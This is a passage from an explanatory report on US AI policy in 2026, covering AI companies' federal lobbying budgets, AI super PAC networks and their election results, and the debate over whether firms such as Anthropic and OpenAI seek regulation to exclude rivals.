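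OpenAI has since been more specific about the rules it wants instead. Its 2026 blueprint for a federal framework included evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important of these requirements depend on testing methods that do not exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws first and the methods took years to develop, companies would have few duties in the meantime, whatever OpenAI had intended.

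The dates in a bill matter as much as the duties it lists. The first FRONTIER Act gave the Commerce Department up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If preemption had begun as soon as the bill became law, California could have lost its incident reports for about six months before the federal ones started. Audits were less of a problem because, if Congress had passed the bill in July 2026, the first federal audits would have been due by July 2027, before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

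The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted Congress to keep the state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. A company that wants one national standard would give up very little by agreeing to this, since it already has to comply with the state laws. If it insists that the state laws end before the replacements are ready, it probably cares more about getting rid of them than about what replaces them.

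The three bills of late 2026 are a less reliable test of what companies want, because they would leave states free to add their own rules. A company could oppose all three because it dislikes regulation, or because it supports strict federal duties but objects to facing additional rules from 50 states. To tell which, one would have to ask whether it would accept the same duties in a bill that overrode state law.

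## Lobbying budgets, trade associations and election spending

The bills before Congress and the state legislatures gave AI companies many more officials to persuade, so the companies have raised their lobbying budgets. But their investors and executives have put far more money into elections than the companies spend on federal lobbying.

### Federal lobbying reports

An organisation that lobbies Congress or federal agencies must generally report every three months who lobbied for it, on which subjects and bills, and what it spent. It does not have to state what it wanted, so companies supporting and opposing the FRONTIER Act could file identical reports.

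The reported amount covers all of an organisation's federal lobbying. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Their totals don't show how much they spent lobbying on safety reporting.

Federal lobbying reports omit much of what companies do to influence policy. They do not cover grants to think tanks, and a chief executive who occasionally meets a senator need not register as a lobbyist. They also exclude lobbying of state officials, although all existing US frontier AI reporting laws are state laws. States keep their own lobbying registers under their own rules, so there is no single figure for a company's lobbying spending nationwide.

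Sources disagree even on federal lobbying totals. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Stan's company figures for the second quarter add up to only $4.4 million. One possible reason is double counting. A company's own total should already include what it paid to outside lobbying firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, so adding the firms' reports would count those fees twice.

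Lobbying spending has risen whichever method is used to measure it. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* reports that Meta spent more than any other large technology company in the third quarter.

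| Who spent | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Google | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June 2026 | About $5 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million | digi.no |
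| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | digi.no |
| All organisations | 2025 | $5.33 billion | LegiList |

The $7.5 million is modest by Washington's standards, about 0.6% of what all organisations spent on federal lobbying in an average quarter of 2025. But Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, even though these companies often want different laws.

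A bigger budget does not mean more opposition to reporting rules. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026 but has supported such rules more often. Meta's total includes any money it spent on other problems, such as the court cases it had just lost over harm to children.

Safety groups' budgets are hard to compare with these figures because the largest groups also spend money on advertising and elections. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. That is more than twice the roughly $37 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying since the beginning of 2024. But Anthropic is one of the nonprofit's main donors.

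### Letting a trade association object

A company can let its trade association oppose a bill on its behalf. Google and Meta, for instance, registered no position on SB 53, while their association, CCIA, asked for changes.

A company can have an innocent reason to stay in a trade association that opposes a bill the company doesn't mind. The association speaks for all its members, and the company may defer to the others on that bill because it needs their help on tax or copyright, and because disagreements are too common to resign over each one.

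The arrangement also suits a company that dislikes the bill but doesn't want to say so. Publicly opposing a safety law can upset customers, employees and the officials who will later enforce it. If the association opposes the bill instead, the company can stay on good terms with the governor's office and negotiate details there. If the bill passes, the company can truthfully say that it never opposed it.

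A trade association's letter doesn't show which members agree with it, and its lobbying report gives only a total for the association. A company's own statements are better evidence of its position. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both it and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while trade groups objected. A company that supports a bill can always say so publicly, so prolonged silence is a reason for some suspicion, but not much more.

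Executives' personal donations also keep political spending separate from a company's official positions. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law in the same year that its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of New York's law.

### The super PAC networks

That campaign came from a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs mostly buy advertisements for or against a candidate. Several super PAC networks now specialise in AI.

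| Network | Known funders | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Brockman and his wife Anna; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz; other investors | Light regulation under one national framework |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei; AI company employees; Anthropic, through the nonprofit | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without an adequate federal law |
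| Meta's committees | Meta, joined by Google in California | State candidates who favour the AI industry |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, including current and former OpenAI employees | Strong AI regulation and workers' rights |

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes it as a $140 million network. One arm, Think Big, is for Democratic candidates, and another, American Mission, is for Republicans. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal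 disclosure rules.

Public First is a rival network with a similar structure. The nonprofit Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Two former members of Congress run it: Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, who also speaks for Americans for Responsible Innovation. By August 2026 Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million, according to Jenkins.

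*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's public education work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check whose money that was.

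The two networks' positions are closer than their advertisements suggest. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future denied that his group opposed state laws and cited its support for the final RAISE Act. Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. The networks disagree mainly about how much Congress should require before it overrides the states.

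Meta has concentrated on state politics. It was prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in the 2026 elections, in states including California, Illinois and Texas, according to New York Times reporting that Jenkins cites. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) adds that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, has spent millions on California races and launched his own super PAC, You Can Push Back, which focuses mainly on regulating AI.

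For a while, supporters of regulation spent more. By late June, safety-minded super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Transformer figures quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). But Leading the Future ended that month with $31.5 million in reserve, while the three Public First super PACs had about $2 million between them.

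### The Alex Bores primary

Most of the safety groups' early money went to Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the winner of the party's June 2026 primary was almost certain to win the seat. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42% of everything they spent on primaries that year.

| Who spent | Purpose | Amount |
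|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | To defeat Bores | $8.15 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | To elect Bores | About $13 million |
| Other groups that favour AI regulation | To elect Bores | About $6 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | To elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |

CNBC reports that Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger original version of the RAISE Act. The group did not object to the version Governor Hochul signed. Her changes were settled six months before the primary, so defeating Bores could no longer affect them.

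Fortune (2026) reported that a Think Big commercial aired during one televised debate claimed corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. A commercial supporting Bores used a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC designed to destroy him.

Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to 35% for Bores, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The industry's donors gained little from the result. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

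It is unclear whether the spending changed who won. Lasher was the favourite and also had Bloomberg's money. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be partly right, but Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future over the same months, which could have raised his standing without any backlash.

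### The November results

Headlines after the 3 November midterm elections usually grouped AI with cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. Across those twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

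*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million on the midterms, more than twice the $79 million spent by AI super PACs. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million of their total in the Ohio Senate race, trying and failing to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown. They were also on the losing side in a Texas Senate race and a Wisconsin House race, in which White records no AI spending. AI groups took part in the other nine races.

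| Race | AI money | Outcome for those who spent it |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 against Josh Turek (D) or for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
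| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Leading the Future lost, Guardrails Alliance won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Won |
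| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |

AI groups spent about $7 million on the losing side of these races and less than $2 million on the winning side, excluding North Carolina, where they spent on both sides. More than half of the losing money was spent in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported Graham. Stan puts their spending higher, at $4.8 million. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent the money in Michigan, Maine and Iowa, and also bought an advertisement in Kansas.

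AI groups spent little on competitive races. White's tracker, described in *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. Days before the election, Sledge found that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to WIRED reporting that Stan cites.

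Super PACs can build impressive records at little risk by spending in safe seats. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Most AI super PACs back incumbents, who usually win anyway. Easy races inflated the record of Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC. Its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

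The November losses are also weak evidence that AI money repels voters. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that nearly all the losing candidates were Republicans and that Democrats won control of Congress that night. A Republican with no AI money would probably have struggled in the same states. The Colorado winner, whom Public First's network helped, was a Democrat. The 41 local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of hostility to the industry, since voters rejected the data centres in 40 of them. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

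### Effort and effect

Spending records are good evidence of how much someone cared about an outcome, but they do not show that the money produced it. In this dispute, they often do not show what the donor wanted either. The largest corporate donor to the side favoring regulation is one of the leading AI developers, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

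A total for "AI industry money" needs to be broken down to be meaningful. Tech Influence Watch's *Beneficiaries*, a table from White's tracker, attributes more than $207 million in federal contributions to the industry in the 2026 election cycle. That total includes $42 million for Donald Trump, who has tried to override state AI laws, and $4 million for a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote one of those laws, California's SB 53. The table also labels the Public First committees as supporters of pro-industry candidates.

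Election results would be a poor guide to voters' views on reporting rules even if the money had decided the elections. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, had collected about 175 advertisements by August, and most did not discuss AI as an issue. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly promised to resist Trump, according to Fortune (2026). A poll by Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters.

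The money may mainly influence politicians. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly signaling that a legislator who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input can expect attacks, or, from Public First's side, support. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) traces the approach to the cryptocurrency industry's success in 2024. After Fairshake's spending that year, Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. If the AI groups' threat worked the same way, its main effect would be to keep legislators from introducing bills, and spending records could not show that.

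So far, the spending seems to have intimidated few politicians. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state Senate in June after attacking AI super PACs by name. Members of both parties in Congress have since proposed stricter bills than those Congress was considering when Leading the Future began. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

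## The charge that AI companies seek regulation to shut out rivals

Several of the companies that lobby and fund campaigns also say they want more regulation. Many critics find this more suspicious than open opposition. They argue that leading developers exaggerate the danger of their products so that governments will adopt rules only those developers can afford to follow.

### The argument and the three claims in it

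The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that only rich companies could pay for the independent testing he wants, and that rules suppressing open models would drive out smaller firms that cannot spend billions on training. In its view, businesses would then have to rent their AI from a company such as Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic can employ people to work through complicated compliance rules, while a ten-person start-up cannot.

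The charge combines the theory that firms seek regulation as a barrier to entry with the claim that AI companies use fear to win support for it. Econlib argues that OpenAI's need to reward its investors tempts it to seek profits through regulation instead of constant innovation. The R Street Institute adds that sincere campaigners persuade lawmakers unfamiliar with a new technology to focus on its harms. Industry lobbyists can then bend the resulting rules.

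People who make this charge often treat three claims as one: that a company benefits from a rule, that it supports the rule for that reason, and that the rule is bad for the public. A smoke alarm manufacturer might lobby for a law requiring alarms in every home purely because it would profit, and the law would still save lives. A company might also sincerely support a safety rule that turns out to ruin its competitors and protect nobody. Evidence about costs and exemptions can show that a company benefits, but showing why it supports the rule takes evidence of what it wanted, and judging the rule requires looking at its effects.

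The charge is also more plausible for licensing, which lets officials keep a rival's product off the market, than for a duty to publish a safety plan, which takes the rival some staff time.

### Altman's licensing proposal, 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licences of companies that broke the rules. He said the system should spare smaller companies and open-source developers. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the leading model, two months earlier.

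Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that requiring a licence to train a model would be like requiring one to write code, and would concentrate power in a few companies. Marc Andreessen instead attacked the motives of some who wanted regulation. In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he retold the story of the bootleggers and Baptists. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

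In October the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis publicly disagreed.

Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger. His departure is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is a weaker answer to Andreessen, who had accepted that some people sincerely believed in the danger and accused the companies of exploiting them.

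Licensing also had supporters who distrusted the companies. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal AI agency and licensing requirements. Fortune (2023) reported that in the same week Hawley criticised a private Senate meeting with technology executives, whom he called "the biggest monopolists in the world". His position was consistent, since a senator can support licensing without wanting the companies to design the system.

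Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was suspicious of OpenAI for a different reason. She noticed that it always asked for rules on models above some threshold, which exempted everything it was already selling. Her complaint and Andreessen's could both be true of the same proposal. A threshold just above GPT-4 would have exempted OpenAI's existing products and burdened the next company to build a better model, although that company might well have been OpenAI.

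### Sacks and Anthropic, 2025

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was pursuing a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

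Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had just endorsed, exempted companies below a revenue threshold from the bill's main duties.

The argument about customers only partly answers the charge. Anthropic earns money from start-ups that build products on its model, Claude, but loses business to start-ups that train their own models. A rule that harmed only the second group could benefit Anthropic by removing competitors and sending it their customers. The exemption answers the charge much better because it covers both kinds of start-up.

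Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state laws. The company had declined to support SB 1047 until legislators amended it, and Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor's experts had recommended disclosure. Anthropic was the only major developer to register support for SB 53, and its support probably helped, but other people had started the campaign for state laws.

### The regulator modelled on FINRA, 2026

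In June 2026 Amodei went further in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and that he predicted people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Two weeks later, the libertarian magazine Reason published *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

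On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerages and is funded by their fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rule changes.

The new body would choose a set of benchmark tests, and any model that scored highly enough would count as "frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money.

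According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted a majority of the watchdog's board to be independent and hoped it would be running by the end of the year. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other AI companies before publishing his essay. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations.

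Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared the regulators that three chief executives had by then proposed. The table adds the alternative that Sacks promoted in August, after he had left government.

| Proposed by | Model | Who would run it | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | Block a release, from the agency's first day |
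| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Review models voluntarily at first, then decide which may enter the US market |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | Certify countries and companies, and deny the rest access to frontier models and markets |
| Sacks | Motion Picture Association, which rates films | An industry association | Issue voluntary ratings |

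In the same article, Axios noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find this harder. Hassabis answered that models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

But Hassabis's exemption depends on how good the model is, while SB 53's depends mainly on the developer's revenue. A small company that trained an excellent model cheaply would escape California's main duties but immediately fall under the body he proposes. Established developers have most reason to fear this kind of company. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, far sooner than many people had expected. Someone worried about weapons or cyberattacks would want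 to test such a model whatever the size of its developer, so the broad coverage does not show bad intent. But it leaves the plan more open to the charge than SB 53 is.

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that even Sacks saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. Much of the criticism was that the body would be too soft. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay its fines than to obey its rules. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that at least 13 brokerages deserved FINRA's "restricted" label in the first year it was available, but FINRA had applied it to none. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the SEC. There is no equivalent body of federal AI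 law.

A weak regulator can still obstruct newcomers if it is strict with them and lenient with its largest members. FINRA's record gives some reason to worry, since whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms.

### Zuckerberg's call with Trump

In mid-August, White House officials described their plan for such a body to Trump and to the main AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg then spoke to Trump by phone during the week of 17 August. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) credits the story to Politico, which relied on unnamed sources.

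Fuller accounts of Zuckerberg's phone call with Trump are milder than Politico's headline, which said Zuckerberg had called a national regulator a flawed idea. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump made the call, and that Zuckerberg asked for appointees who shared Trump's preference for light regulation but did not ask him to abandon the plan. 张, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that Zuckerberg had argued publicly that month against any policy that delayed releases, even by a month, because of competition with China. The White House continued to consider the plan after the call.

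Meta's opposition may be evidence against the charge, since Meta is one of the richest established companies and might have been expected to welcome the regulator if such companies expected to gain from it. But Meta also releases open models, which a testing requirement could obstruct more than closed models like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Hassabis's plan would require developers to repair weaknesses discovered after release, which is harder with an open model because its developer cannot recall the copies. The plan might therefore have favoured closed models over open ones, whatever the size of the company.

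### The critics of September 2026

The accusations multiplied after Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He mentioned that earlier calls for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. He offered outside evaluators desks and access badges at Anthropic, and suggested METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI within a day.

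Sacks replied that the companies were asking to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and that METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson built on this in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), arguing that Amodei wanted audits, a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily. Erickson said Amodei had left out product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic more.

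Erickson draws a good contrast between audits and liability, but it fits Anthropic's record poorly. In 2024 the company proposed that a developer should share liability if its inadequate safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Erickson also named Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but he reported in the same column that it makes more than $60 billion a year in profit, so it can clearly afford an audit. His argument is stronger as a warning about restrictions on open models than as one about compliance costs.

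He disclosed that he had asked Claude to connect the events, and that it had written most of the column and concluded that they looked like a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture. That conclusion adds no evidence, because a chatbot asked to connect facts will usually find a connection.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, called the result "regulatory robbery" but rejected the word "capture", which implies that an industry took over rules made by someone else. In his view, big business had created these rules and so had no need to capture them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in its *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, had made the similar point that established AI companies often write regulation themselves. Carney's distinction matters less under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which covers laws an industry obtains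 from the beginning as well as agencies it wins over later. His account also exaggerates the companies' role in the existing state laws, though it describes Hassabis's proposal fairly well.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation and thought Trump was a fool for denying the need for it, but objected to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei was ahead in the race when he asked everyone to slow down. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also thought the proposed monitoring would achieve little because METR, unlike a banking regulator, could not punish a company.

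The columnist Ann Coulter made the accusation bluntly in the title of *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026). Mollie Hemingway, quoted in LaChance's *Mollie Hemingway* (2026), feared political control as much as monopoly. She said the people behind the alarm about AI wanted to censor others after Trump left office.

These critics would not support the same law. Erickson's argument leads towards liability instead of audits, while Noah and Karpf want public officials to regulate AI without depending on the companies. Readers therefore cannot tell from an accusation of capture whether the accuser wants more regulation or less.

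### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between companies about slowing down. Erickson considered this line the strongest evidence for the cartel charge. Gold reported that by October AI companies were discussing antitrust in Washington.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could be one. Such an agreement may be illegal even if the companies mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding between engineers protected the public from unsafe work. Companies have much more freedom to lobby together. In 1961 the Court held that the Sherman Act did not stop railroads from campaigning jointly for laws that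 would hurt truckers.

Anthropic can carry out much of Amodei's plan, such as slowing its own work or giving METR a desk, without help from antitrust regulators. It needs legal protection only for a mutual promise to slow down, and it has a reason to want one, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way for the companies to hold safety talks.

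Illegal cartels do not usually ask for government involvement in public. But a public request does not prove innocence, because the most durable cartels have had government approval. American airlines, for example, did not need secret meetings to keep out competitors while the Civil Aeronautics Board was refusing those competitors permission to fly.

A joint slowdown would also benefit companies differently from an entry barrier. Developers spend enormous sums trying to overtake each other, and they could all save money by agreeing to stop. But a limit on the most advanced models would restrain the leaders first and give their rivals time to catch up. The leaders would lose their advantage unless the government imposed the limit on outsiders too. A slowdown would act as an entry barrier if the limit, or the conditions for passing it, were harder for newcomers to meet.

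On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring a model by perplexity, which records how well it predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but objected that perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable.

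If AI companies judged one another's safeguards, the leading ones could delay a rival by finding its safeguards inadequate. They would have less opportunity to do so if a public agency judged safeguards against published criteria.

### What the companies did about other rules

The charge that OpenAI wanted expensive rules to drive out competitors is hard to reconcile with its lobbying. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed yearly audits and large penalties. OpenAI had also lobbied for lighter rules in Europe before Altman proposed licensing. The AI Now Institute describes large parts of the industry fighting SB 1047 "with all their might" although the bill covered only a very narrow class of models.

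A defender of the charge can reply that companies choose which rules to support. Hviid and Olczak's model implies that a rule can be too expensive for a firm even if it would remove a competitor. Amodei does prefer flexible rules, and Lawfare quotes his warning that "it is just very easy to set rules about the wrong things". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute offers a simpler explanation. She says public fear has made it impossible for chief executives to oppose every rule, so each tries to get into "the driver's seat".

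The charge that AI companies selectively support regulation to shut out rivals is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's requests in California in 2025. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to exempt small developers, whereas a company hoping to burden start-ups would have wanted the law to cover them. The objections to exempting developers by size came from trade associations that opposed the bill.

The federal government has also been harsh towards companies that asked for rules. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* points out that Anthropic lobbied for export controls on Nvidia chips, and that the government then used export controls against Anthropic's own models. The chip controls could have helped Anthropic by holding back Chinese developers, so it had a self-interested reason to support them. But the June order against its models shows that a company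 may have little control over a government it has helped to alarm.

Scientists outside the companies have often asked for more regulation than the companies have. Yoshua Bengio, who runs a nonprofit research organisation, told Hassabis's supporters that the proposed system needed a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules, with independent audits. His position is evidence that someone with no rival to exclude can want audits, though it does not show why Hassabis wants a standards body.

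The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, Delangue's company hosts open models, and LeCun worked for Meta when he made his accusation. In May 2026, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to postpone an order on AI (Fortune, 2026). None of this refutes what the accusers say about licensing or open models. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss Amodei's argument because Anthropic might profit from it and still accept Andreessen's, since his firm might profit too.

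### The charge that safety groups are fronts

Critics also accuse the nonprofits calling for regulation of speaking for wealthy donors or for a rival company. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for a network of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

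Erickson extended the argument to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the industry was "gambling with our lives". Erickson wrote that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. Coxon also held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Erickson wrongly said that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn led it, though both men invested.

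The financial ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they do not show who influenced whom. Both donors supported AI safety work years before Anthropic existed and may have invested in the company for the same reason. Coxon is also an odd choice of agent, because he attacked Anthropic weeks before its flotation, and Erickson himself cites a report that the company would warn investors about a public backlash against AI.

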